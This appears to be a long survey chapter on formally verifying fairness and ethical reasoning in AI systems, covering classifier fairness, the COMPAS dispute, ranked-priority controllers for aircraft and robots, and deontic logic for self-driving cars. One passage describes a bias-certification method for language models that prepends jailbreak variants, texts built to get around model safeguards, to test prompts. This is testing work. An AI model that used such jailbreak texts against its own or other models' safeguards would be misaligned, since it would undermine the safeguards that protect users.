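A much easier way to prove individual fairness is to delete the protected attribute from the inputs. Two people who differ only in that attribute then have identical inputs, so the classifier must give them the same answer. This one-sentence proof works for a network of any size.

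Individual fairness can also be a weak guarantee. Suppose 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in a certain postcode, and a bank refuses everyone who lives there and approves everyone else. The bank approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B without using anyone's group in its decisions. Lenders in the United States once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, many of them Black, a practice known as redlining. A bank that used a classifier to do the same today could have a valid proof of individual fairness. Zhang and Sun mention the correlation between protected and other attributes as one reason why fairness is hard to enforce, but the property they work with does not account for it.

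Correlations can also make a network fail verification because of records that hardly any real applicant will match. The census data records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so flipping only the sex of a husband produces a female husband. A network that treats the two records differently violates the property. Engineers can tell the verifier to ignore such records, but then they have to decide which combinations are impossible and which are merely rare. A 25-year-old cannot have 20 years of work experience, but might have nine.

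Kusner and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition called *counterfactual fairness* to address proxies. It requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to the other group and everything that group membership influences, not just the attribute itself, had changed accordingly. In the postcode example, an applicant from group B might then have lived elsewhere and received the loan, in which case the bank would fail the test. To check this formally, someone must supply a causal model of how group membership affects, for example, where people live and what they earn. Social scientists disagree about such models, and a solver can't determine which one is right.

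### Comparing groups

The postcode example looks unfair because of its effect on whole groups, which definitions of *group fairness* address. The simplest, demographic parity, requires the classifier to approve members of each group at the same or nearly the same rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of discrimination.

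A rate is a probability, so proving something about it requires a population model that gives the probability of each kind of applicant. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income of 50 or more. In the population model, incomes are spread evenly from 20 to 100 in group A and from 12 to 92 in group B. The lender then approves 62.5% of group A and 52.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.84, which meets the four-fifths rule. If incomes in group B actually run from 5 to 85, the lender approves 43.75% of them and the ratio is 0.70, so the same classifier fails the rule.

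The rates are harder to calculate for a neural network, so verifiers bound them by adding up the probabilities of regions, as one could for accuracy. Suppose the regions where the network provably approves everyone contain 49% of group B, and the regions where it provably refuses everyone contain 44%. The approval rate for group B is then between 49% and 56%. If the rate for group A is between 60% and 65%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.93, so the verifier has to keep splitting regions. Once it has narrowed the rates to 52–53% and 62–63%, the ratio is at least 0.825 and the proof is complete.

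Albarghouthi and colleagues used this approach in FairSquare (2017), which takes the population model as a small program and uses an SMT solver to find the regions. Justicia, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021), handles simpler classifiers such as decision trees. It treats the protected attributes as choices and the other attributes as random, then searches for the choices that make approval most and least likely. This identifies the most and least favoured groups, including combinations such as older women, who may fare worse than either women or older people in general. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, by Boetius and colleagues, uses the bounding and splitting techniques of ordinary network verifiers, which cut solving times on several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

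Faster solvers don't make the population model more accurate, though. Group fairness compares averages, so proving it is hard for the same reason as proving an accuracy figure. A lender can measure group fairness on a sample instead, but at the margin and confidence used earlier for accuracy, it needs about 26,500 people from each group. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, the lender needs about 530,000 applications.

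With language models, even the flip test becomes statistical, because there are too many possible prompts to search and the answers are free text. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary and colleagues introduced LLMCert-B, a method that takes a set of prompts differing only in the demographic group they mention and puts a randomly drawn prefix in front of them. The prefixes may be random strings or variants of jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A detector judges whether the answers are biased, and the method uses repeated draws to compute a confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result. If 50 independent draws all came out unbiased, a standard 95% interval would run from 92.9% to 100%.

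What Chaudhary and colleagues call a certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, holds only for the chosen prompts and distribution of prefixes, and depends on the detector, so it isn't a proof over all inputs. It is closer to the lender's accuracy figure than to the proof that no overindebted applicant gets a loan.

### Three equalities that cannot all hold

In 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that label reoffended. Both sides had correct figures but used different definitions of group fairness.

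Four quantities are involved, and each can differ between groups:

- the *base rate* p, the share of people who reoffend
- the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who reoffend
- the *false-negative rate* (FNR), the share of those who reoffend whom the classifier did not flag
- the *false-positive rate* (FPR), the share of those who do not reoffend whom the classifier flagged anyway.

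Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, pointed out that the first three determine the fourth:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the classifier correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p)N who do not reoffend gives the formula.

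Suppose the classifier has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.25 in two groups of 1,600 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 800 | 320 |
| Correctly flagged | 600 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 800 | 1,280 |
| False-positive rate | 18.75% | 4.7% |

People in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as people in group B who will not reoffend. When base rates differ, a classifier that correctly flags anyone can have equal PPV, FNR and FPR across the two groups only if it never flags anyone wrongly. No verifier can therefore certify all three equalities for a classifier that does flag some people wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores. Unless base rates are equal or predictions are perfect, a score can't mean the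 same probability of reoffending in both groups and also have the same average in both groups, among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

The formula also suggests that Northpointe could have removed only part of the gap in COMPAS's false-positive rates by equalizing PPV and FNR across groups. The base rates in ProPublica's data were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the PPV had been 61% and the FNR 38% for both groups, the false-positive rates would still have been about 41% and 25%, a gap of 16 percentage points compared with the original 21.

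These base rates count new arrests rather than new crimes. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. This is a grounding problem, because every definition in this dispute uses the symbol "reoffends", but the data only show who was arrested.

One reply to the impossibility result is that nobody needs all three equalities, because the context shows which one matters. If a flag keeps someone in jail until trial, equal false-positive rates seem most important, since a false positive jails an innocent person. If a flag places someone in a support programme, equal false-negative rates matter more, because it is worse to miss people who need help. A judge who reads a score as a probability needs a given score to mean the same probability for everyone.

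This is a good reply. Once a court has chosen one definition, a verifier can again check whether the tool meets it under a population model. But courts have used COMPAS scores for several kinds of decision, and choosing a definition for one kind doesn't settle which to use for the others. Even for one kind of decision, defendants and potential victims may disagree about which errors are worse.

Equalising false-positive rates across groups can also conflict with individual fairness, because the simplest way to do it is often to use a different cut-off for each group. Two people of different races with the same record and score can then get different decisions if their score falls between the cut-offs. Vidal and Ferry note more generally that notions of fairness are sometimes incompatible. A verifier can confirm that a classifier meets a chosen notion of fairness, or show that a set of notions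 is contradictory, but it cannot determine which notion to choose.

### Fairness as an obligation

In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) start from the obligation instead of the classifier. They combine deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, with operators for time. They state axioms about fairness and explainability, describe COMPAS and a loan prediction system in the same notation, and use an automated theorem prover to check whether the systems have the required properties. Both systems failed some of the fairness and non-discrimination properties.

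A proof about COMPAS has to start from statements about how the tool behaves, because nobody outside Northpointe can search its inputs for an unfair pair, as Fairify does with a neural network. If the premises are that error rates differ between two groups and that they should not, the violation follows in a step or two. Most of the work is establishing the first premise from data and defending the second. Northpointe could accept every step of such a proof and still reject the definition of fairness in its premises.

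Unlike the equations above, the logic can express a violation, because "the system ought to be fair" is compatible with "the system is not fair", while "the system is fair" contradicts it. The logic's operators for time can also express that an obligation always holds, so that a lender must meet it again after retraining its classifier on new data.

*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to systems that look for signs of mental illness in people's financial records. Among other things, its rules forbid a system to use data without valid consent and require a responsible system to be fair. The SMT solver Z3 confirmed that the rules are consistent, but in the example it produced, the system collects and uses no data. Adedeji and colleagues then used Z3 to check whether each rule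 could be violated. Z3 found every violation impossible, but this result was guaranteed because the rules were already among its constraints. Such a test can catch a badly written formula, but it involves no real system and no data.

The formulas represent fairness with a single symbol, Fair(S), which means that system S satisfies "a defined fairness criterion", but they don't specify the criterion. For COMPAS, Fair(S) would be false if the criterion were equal false-positive rates, and roughly true if it were equal predictive value.

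## Ethical robots and unmanned aircraft: checking an order of priorities

When two definitions of fairness conflict, someone has to decide which takes priority. One way to record that decision is to rank the values and have the system follow the ranking whenever every option breaks some rule. Several researchers have built robot and aircraft controllers that work this way and verified that the controllers follow the ranking. These programs are easier to verify than neural networks because people wrote the ethical reasoning as explicit rules. The shutdown case discussed later also involves ranked values, but the system has to learn them.

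### An aircraft that ranks its violations

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, verified an agent that chooses the most ethical plan available, given the information it has. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, explains the design for an unmanned aircraft.

The agent is a beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) program. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, such as "an intruder is approaching head-on". Its desires are goals, such as avoiding a collision, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer supplies the agent's plans. Each plan has an event that triggers it, the beliefs the agent must hold for it to apply, and the steps to take. In normal flight these plans follow the Rules of the Air, and the researchers assume that following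 them is ethical.

Ethical reasoning starts when the agent has no applicable plan or has tried one that didn't work. The agent then gets new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. An ethical policy gives every concern a rank, with higher numbers for worse violations. The ranks depend on the phase of flight, because the same manoeuvre can be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground. To compare two plans, the agent finds the highest rank at which they differ and prefers the plan with fewer violations there. This order is lexicographic, meaning that lower-ranked violations matter only when the plans tie at every higher rank.

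In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, so the agent turns right, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The planner then offers three plans:

| Plan | Violations it risks (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) |
| Emergency landing | Rule to stay above 500 feet (2), hitting objects on the ground (3), hitting an aircraft (4) |
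| Return to base | Hitting an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. If the intruder matches that turn too, the remaining plans are to land or return to base, and both risk hitting an aircraft. Landing also risks hitting something on the ground, so the agent returns to base.

Dennis and colleagues verified the agent with AJPF, a model checker that works on the agent program itself. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan could succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each concern. Together, these properties mean that if the chosen plan risks violating a concern, every other untried plan risks violating one that is at least as serious. The model had 54 states, and each proof took 21 to 25 seconds.

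The four properties are slightly weaker than the policy. Landing and returning to base both risk a violation of rank 4, so an agent that chose to land would also satisfy the four properties. Dennis and colleagues mention that further properties of the same kind can show that the agent always picks the best plan.

None of these properties could show that the ranking is right. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff or carry on towards an aircraft with people on board. The ranks run from 1, the least unethical, for damaging itself to 4 for hitting the other aircraft, so it turns left. But the program listing in the paper reverses these ranks, probably by misprint, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. If the agent used the listed ranks, it would carry straight on, and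 a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the least unethical plan under its policy.

The proofs also take the planner's labels for granted. The researchers wrote the labelled plans for these scenarios by hand.

### A person, a robot and a hole

A robot can also simulate its actions to predict which harms they would cause. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" that does this and tested it on small robots called e-pucks. One e-puck had to reach a target while others, which stood in for people, moved towards a hole. The first e-puck could save them by getting in their way, because they steered around obstacles. With one "person", it succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

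In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine so that they could verify it. The engine simulates each available action and scores the outcome for humans and for the robot. In Winfield's description, being safe scores 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. The engine keeps the actions with the lowest total for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for the robot. The robot picks whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

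To check the engine by itself, Dennis and colleagues gave it four abstract actions. Each could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the model checker covered them all. The check proved that if the engine predicts that its chosen action will end with the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.

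This property is about predictions, so if the simulator wrongly predicts that someone will stop at the edge, the engine can let them fall without violating the property. Proving it also can't show that the order is good, because the engine's designers decided that humans come before robots.

It also covers only the actions available at one moment. Dennis and colleagues showed the effect of this limit by putting the engine in a simulated world, a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the middle and two people. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that a person never falls in if the robot believes that they are in danger and that it has a safe path to them. But a second, probabilistic model checker calculated that one person has a 71.9% chance of falling in, while the other never does.

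The robot can't detect that anyone is in danger until they have moved, so it first moves toward its goal in the far corner. The hole then lies between it and one of the people. Once that person is at the edge, the robot can't reach them, so every action ends with them in the hole and the proved property holds whatever the robot does. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can't predict that an action will leave it with only bad options.

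The proof also assumes that each action has at most one outcome of each type. With several people at risk, Winfield's scores give three collisions a total of 12 and one fall a score of 10. The engine would therefore let one person fall into the hole to spare three others a collision, even though nobody would fall under the alternative.

### From the grid to a real robot

The results on the grid were very different from those with the e-pucks, so we can infer little about one from a proof about the other. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by verifying the ethical reasoning code that a robot actually ran. They wrote it in a restricted form of Python, and a program translated it automatically for the model checker.

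The robot was a NAO, a small humanoid. Its test code of ethics was Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and the robot's own safety third. A second NAO played a human walking towards a dangerous object. The first robot predicted the human's path and walked over to block it, even when this put the robot in danger or meant ignoring a command. Its estimates of walking times were inaccurate, but it replanned about once a second and still got into position in time.

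With two possible tasks to compare, the model had 1,192 states, and each of the three laws took 43 to 52 seconds to verify. With three tasks, Bremner and colleagues gave up after a week. The model checker was checking every combination of comparison results, including impossible ones, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. Once they excluded these, the proofs finished, but the model still had 1,708,076 states and each law took 64 to 76 hours.

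This is the state explosion that Emerson and colleagues described, and it comes more from the verification method than from the ethics. A general argument that a program picks the best item from any consistently ordered list would cover any number of tasks, which would be useful here because the robot compared five tasks in some of the experiments.

### Formal Raising

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using such a ranking while an AI system is still learning. They build on "model raising", a proposal by Aydin and colleagues that language models should acquire values from the start of training, alongside their capabilities. Formal Raising adds an explicit ethical model that people can inspect and change.

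The ethical model is a list of properties. Each property Pᵢ has a priority and a marker that shows whether it is a hard constraint. It also has a violation predicate vᵢ(a), which is 1 if action a violates the property and 0 if it doesn't. For each priority level L, the reasoner counts the violations:

V_L(a) = the sum of vᵢ(a) over all properties with priority L.

The reasoner compares two actions at the highest level where their counts differ and prefers the one with the lower count. The priorities only give an order, so a priority of 100 is not twice as important as one of 50. Hard constraints come before all the levels. The reasoner rejects an action that breaks a hard constraint whenever another action breaks none. If every action breaks one, it reports that. If two actions have the same count at every level, it reports that the ethical model is underdetermined, meaning the model doesn't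 decide between them. A person can then choose between the actions or add a property.

In Drechsler and Plump's main example, an attacker asks where someone is. The system can tell the truth or give false information:

| Property (priority) | Violations if it tells the truth | Violations if it gives false information |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of life (100) | 1 | 0 |
| Truthfulness (50) | 0 | 1 |

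The counts differ at level 100, so the reasoner selects the lie. The ranking produces this exception without a separate rule that allows lying to save a life, and the reasoner still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness.

If the two priorities are swapped, the counts still differ at level 100, but that level now represents truthfulness, so the reasoner ranks telling the attacker where the person is above the other action. If both properties have the same priority, each action has one violation at that level and the reasoner reports a tie.

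Drechsler and Plump demonstrate their program with examples and don't prove that it always follows the comparison rule, but such a proof would be easy. The program's six properties allow 64 combinations of violations for each action, or 4,096 pairs, and a computer can check them all. The proof would be valid for all three rankings, because the comparison rule is the same whichever property has the higher priority. It would be just as valid for the system that reveals the person's location.

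The verdict also depends on which options the reasoner receives. If the system can refuse to answer without endangering anyone, refusing violates neither property and comes first under all three rankings.

### Where counting goes wrong

Drechsler and Plump describe their scheme as intentionally simple, and some of its consequences are hard to accept. A violation predicate doesn't record how serious a violation is, so endangering one person and endangering a thousand each count as one violation of the protection of life. The reasoner then breaks the tie at lower levels. If the action that endangers only one person also requires a lie, the reasoner chooses the truthful action that endangers a thousand.

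Hard constraints can cause similar trouble. In the example model, non-discrimination is a hard constraint and the protection of life is not. In Drechsler and Plump's illustration, a system could discriminate to avoid a minor inconvenience, and the reasoner sensibly rejects that option. But it would also reject discrimination if the only alternative were to endanger someone's life.

The counts also depend on how engineers divide values into properties. If truthfulness and privacy have the same priority, telling a lie and revealing a secret rank as equally bad. If someone adds a property called "do not deceive" at that level, lying violates two properties and ranks as worse, although nobody's values have changed. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, point out that researchers don't yet understand what makes a suitable basic unit for ethical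 reasoning. Their aircraft agent treated hitting people and hitting aircraft as separate concerns, though both are about safety.

Drechsler and Plump suggest refinements such as thresholds, partial orders and quantitative risk, and there are also alternatives to ranking. But a better way of comparing violations would not help the system recognise them. In another of their examples, an assistant can either steer a user with misleading emotional pressure or present the facts and leave the decision to the user. The reasoner selects the second option because the first violates autonomy and non-manipulation. However, the reasoner does not process the conversation itself. Another component has to decide that the pressure was manipulative and set the symbol to true, and no sensor measures manipulation in the way that the sensors on ACAS Xu aircraft measure distance. Drechsler and Plump admit that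 a formally correct decision may be inappropriate if that component makes a mistake.

Drechsler and Plump propose "raising" a model by turning the reasoner's verdicts into training examples and its ties into questions for a human teacher, but they report no experiment in which a model learned this way. A network trained on correct verdicts could still get new cases wrong. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques, and suggest specifying parts of the system around it, such as its tool calls.

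### What to prove when nobody agrees on the answer

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, ask which properties are worth proving if people disagree about the right decision. Their example is the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Dennis and Fisher reject the view that a system is correct by construction, and needs no further verification, once the people affected have approved its values and their order. They reject it because of what happened with a smart home they had programmed.

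The home followed the principle of double effect, which has roots in Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. When a fire breaks out at night, people need light to find their way out. Having the lights on was therefore a bad consequence that was also the means to everyone's safety, so the principle ruled it out and the home didn't evacuate anyone.

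Each line of this specification looks reasonable, so someone who had to approve it could easily miss the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. That makes it a side effect of the evacuation rather than a means to it, so the home is allowed to turn on the lights. The verdict changes because the fire and the values are described differently, though they are the same as before.

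Dennis and Fisher recommend verifying, among other properties, that the program correctly implements its ethical theory, for example by always choosing the least unethical option. The proofs about the aircraft, the consequence engine and the NAO are all of this type. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet similarly derives properties from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules. These proofs can catch programming errors without requiring anyone to agree about dilemmas. But an aircraft with its priorities reversed would also pass, as would the smart home, which applied the principle of double effect exactly as its programmers had written it.

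Dennis and Fisher also recommend proving that the system does the right thing in specific scenarios where the answer is clear. For example, the smart home should always evacuate people in a fire, day or night. They describe a similar check on an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The model checker tried every combination of available landing sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

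Scenario properties are better for checking values because they can show that a ranking is wrong. An aircraft with reversed ranks would fail a requirement never to continue towards people when it could turn into the runway lights instead. Such a proof can also cover every combination of background conditions. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat these checks as its ranking changes. But someone has to think of each scenario, and the method works only where people agree on what should happen. For example, it can rule out a ranking that leaves people in a burning house, but it gives no basis for choosing between two rankings that both get them out and differ only on the trolley problem.

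Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, propose checks that require no agreement about ethics. They write ethical decisions as if-then rules and search them for gaps, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy. These are real faults, but "complete" means only that the rules' conditions and conclusions link up with one another, so a set of rules requiring a care robot to ignore every patient could pass.

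Another property that needs no agreed ranking is that a system should never choose an action if an alternative violates fewer of the same values and no others. If the system in the attacker example can safely refuse to answer, this property rules out both lying and telling the truth, however anyone ranks life and truthfulness. But in a real dilemma, each option usually violates a value that the others don't, so the property rules out nothing.

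## Self-driving cars: stating obligations in logic

The controllers in the previous section chose the least serious violation when every option broke some rule. Driving rules also have to cover what a car should do after it has broken one. A car that has got too close to the one in front ought to drop back, and it has that duty only because it has already failed to keep a safe distance.

Researchers who formally verify self-driving cars have mostly written requirements in temporal logic, such as "the car always keeps its distance". One moment of tailgating makes that statement false, but "the car ought to keep its distance" remains true, just as an unfair classifier still ought to be fair.

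Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argue that "always" can't replace "ought". Whatever is always true is true now, so no car could break an obligation written with "always". The logic also couldn't determine what a car should do after a violation. "The car always keeps its distance, and it is not keeping its distance now" is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies every statement, including both "the car drops back" and "the car speeds up".

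An engineer could instead write "the car always keeps its distance or brakes". But a car that repeatedly gets too close and then brakes satisfies this formula as well as a car that never gets too close. The formula doesn't show that keeping a distance is the duty and braking is only the remedy for failing to do so.

### A contradiction from sensible rules

Deontic logic adds an operator O, where O p means "it ought to be that p". Something is prohibited if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give two axioms of standard deontic logic:

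- K: if O(p → q) and O p, then O q.
- D: O p and O(not p) are never both true.

Now take four statements about a car, where k means that it keeps its distance and b means that it brakes.

| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The car ought to keep its distance. | O k |
| It ought to be that if the car keeps its distance, it does not brake. | O(k → not b) |
| If the car is not keeping its distance, it ought to brake. | not k → O b |
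| The car is not keeping its distance. | not k |

Most drivers would accept all four statements, since needless braking endangers the cars behind. But the top two formulas imply O(not b) by axiom K, and the bottom two imply O b. Axiom D rules out both obligations holding at once, so the four statements are inconsistent.

In 1963, Roderick Chisholm described this puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise from breaking another duty. Moving the brackets, so that the duty to brake becomes O(not k → b), removes the contradiction, but also the conclusion that the car ought to brake now. The new formula also adds nothing, because it already follows from O k. O k also implies O(not k → not b), a duty not to brake when tailgating.

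Dyadic deontic logics avoid the problem with a conditional operator, O(q/p), which means "given p, it ought to be that q". In one version that Benzmüller and colleagues describe, O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best situations in which p holds. Suppose the best situations are those in which the car keeps its distance and doesn't brake, the next best are those in which it is too close and brakes, and all others are worse. Then the car ought to keep its distance, and given that it is too close, it ought to brake. These duties are consistent because the first concerns the best of all situations, while the second concerns the best of those in which the car is too close.

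### Obligations from the values of futures

Dominance Act Utilitarianism, a logic by the philosopher John Horty, derives duties from the choices an agent has. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopted it for cars and developed it further in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021).

In this logic, time is a tree whose branches are possible futures, each with a numerical value. An action is the set of futures that remain possible after the agent takes it. An agent "sees to it that" A if A is true in every future in its chosen action, so that neither chance nor other drivers can prevent it. One action dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, all of its futures are at least as good as all of the other's, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it. The definition of obligation is then:

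The agent ought to see to it that A if and only if every optimal action guarantees A.

Suppose a car is behind a slower one on a two-lane road. Staying behind leads to futures worth 8 or 9, and pulling into the opposite lane leads to futures worth between 0 and 5. Staying behind is the only optimal action, so the car ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, returning to its lane leads to futures worth 4 or 5, and remaining in the opposite lane leads to a crash worth 0, so now it ought to return. This new obligation follows from the values of the futures, without a separate rule for cars that have wrongly pulled out. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a similar overtaking example to show how breaking one obligation produces the next.

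But in this logic, anything that all the optimal actions guarantee is an obligation. If staying behind also guarantees low energy use, the car ought to use little energy, even if nobody considered energy when assigning the values.

Dominance also ignores probabilities. If pulling out has even a tiny chance of leading to a future worth 10, staying behind no longer dominates it. Both actions are then optimal, so the duty to stay in the lane disappears.

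### Checking whether a system has an obligation

The model checker that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built tests whether a system has an obligation, which is different from whether it meets one. The system is an automaton, a set of states connected by actions, with a weight on each transition. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each action available at the start, find the best and worst total values of the runs that begin with it.
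2. Discard any action whose best value is below another action's worst value.
3. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every run that begins with a remaining action satisfies A. If so, the system has the obligation.

The running time is of order

2σ(|T| + c + |T| × 2^|φ|),

where |T| is the number of states and transitions, σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, c is the cost of finding the best and worst values, and |φ| is the length of the formula inside the obligation. The exponential part is the cost of ordinary model checking, so for short formulas the "ought" adds little beyond comparing values. Adding more cars is a bigger problem because it multiplies the number of states. Conditional obligations are also expensive. If it takes τ steps to tell whether the condition holds, some terms grow by a factor of σ^τ, which is more than a million for four transitions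 and ten steps.

An agent that always takes an optimal action meets all its obligations by definition. A positive result therefore shows designers which obligations follow from their weights, but not whether those weights are right.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules proposed by Mobileye, which was then part of Intel. The proposal aims for zero accidents if every car follows the rules. In short, they are:

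1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes.

RSS also defines how far a car must stay behind the one in front. In the worst case, the front car, travelling at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at the highest possible rate B. It stops after v_f²/(2B). The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes a time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

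d = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If the rear car has to brake at only 4 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 metres. If it has to brake at 8 m/s², it is about 13 metres. So the formula is precise, but someone still has to choose between roomier traffic and a rule that relies on emergency braking.

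Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised the rules but not the physics, and left out rules 4 and 5 because they considered them too vague. Their formula for rule 2 uses one symbol for a reckless cut-in, so something outside the logic has to determine which cut-ins are reckless.

Even rule 1 was not straightforward to state. The first version says that the car ought to see to it that it never hits the car in front. This obligation sensibly lapses once a collision is unavoidable, but it also lapses if every action leaves open some future with a collision, which is nearly always the case over a long drive. A weaker version requires the car to refrain from deliberately causing a collision. In this logic, an agent deliberately causes something if its action guarantees it and the agent could have acted otherwise. A car could therefore take a large risk and still satisfy the weaker version, because the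 risk doesn't guarantee a collision.

For rule 3, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first tried "no car proceeds unless every other car has given way". If a car skids on a wet road and can't stop, this rule implies that the car ought to make every other car give way, which is unreasonable. They replaced it with "a car that has not been granted the right of way does not proceed". This probably doesn't help, because the new rule is equivalent to "the car has been granted the right of way or does not proceed", so a skidding car would still be obliged to make the others grant it the right of way. They also obliged the cars as a group to let some car go, because otherwise they could all obey rule 3 by standing still.

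They wrote rule 6 as an obligation not to wait for a perfect gap in their 2020 paper, but as a permission in their 2021 paper. A car that always waits for a perfect gap violates the obligation but not the permission. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires deciding whether it is wrong for a car to drive that timidly, or if it only makes the car slow.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also found that, under their interpretation, RSS has the unwelcome consequence of allowing a car to facilitate accidents between other cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and others. But a car that brakes repeatedly can make the driver behind do the same, until a third car runs into the second. They interpret RSS as allowing the first car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident, and in Horty's logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it.

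The equivalence is valid, but much of the argument depends on the interpretation. The logic's definition of doing something also requires the action to guarantee the result, but repeated braking usually only makes an accident more likely. Still, the braking car example shows a gap in RSS, even without the logic.

### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their model checker on a published controller by Alain Girault that merges a car onto a highway and takes it off. Girault had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses the controller. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas modelled one such car as an automaton and allowed for other cars that drive recklessly.

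Model checking showed that the car had no obligation to avoid collisions in any state where one was possible, because another driver could always hit it. Even assuming that no collision occurs, the car had no obligation to ensure that outcome, because it still depended on both drivers.

They then changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield and another car was aggressive. When they gave yielding a high weight, the car had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When they changed the weights so that not yielding was also optimal, the car lost that obligation and gained permission to drive aggressively. In another test, they imagined that the car was an ambulance and found that weights favouring patient cruising took away its permission to leave the highway early.

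### Learned policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn a high total reward. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) adapts the logic to such agents by replacing dominance with expected value. In the overtaking example, suppose staying behind is worth 8.5 on average, and pulling out is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it ends in a crash. With a 30% risk of a crash, pulling out is worth 7 on average, so the car ought to stay behind. With a 10% risk, it is worth 9, so the car ought to pull out. Unlikely benefits no longer cancel a duty, but the logic forbids a 10% chance of a crash only if a crash is assigned a very low value.

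They also defined strategic obligations, which cover an agent's whole policy. Suppose the best plan is to pull out, overtake and return. Pulling out doesn't guarantee that the car returns, so returning isn't an obligation at that moment under the earlier definition. But it is a strategic obligation, because every optimal policy includes it.

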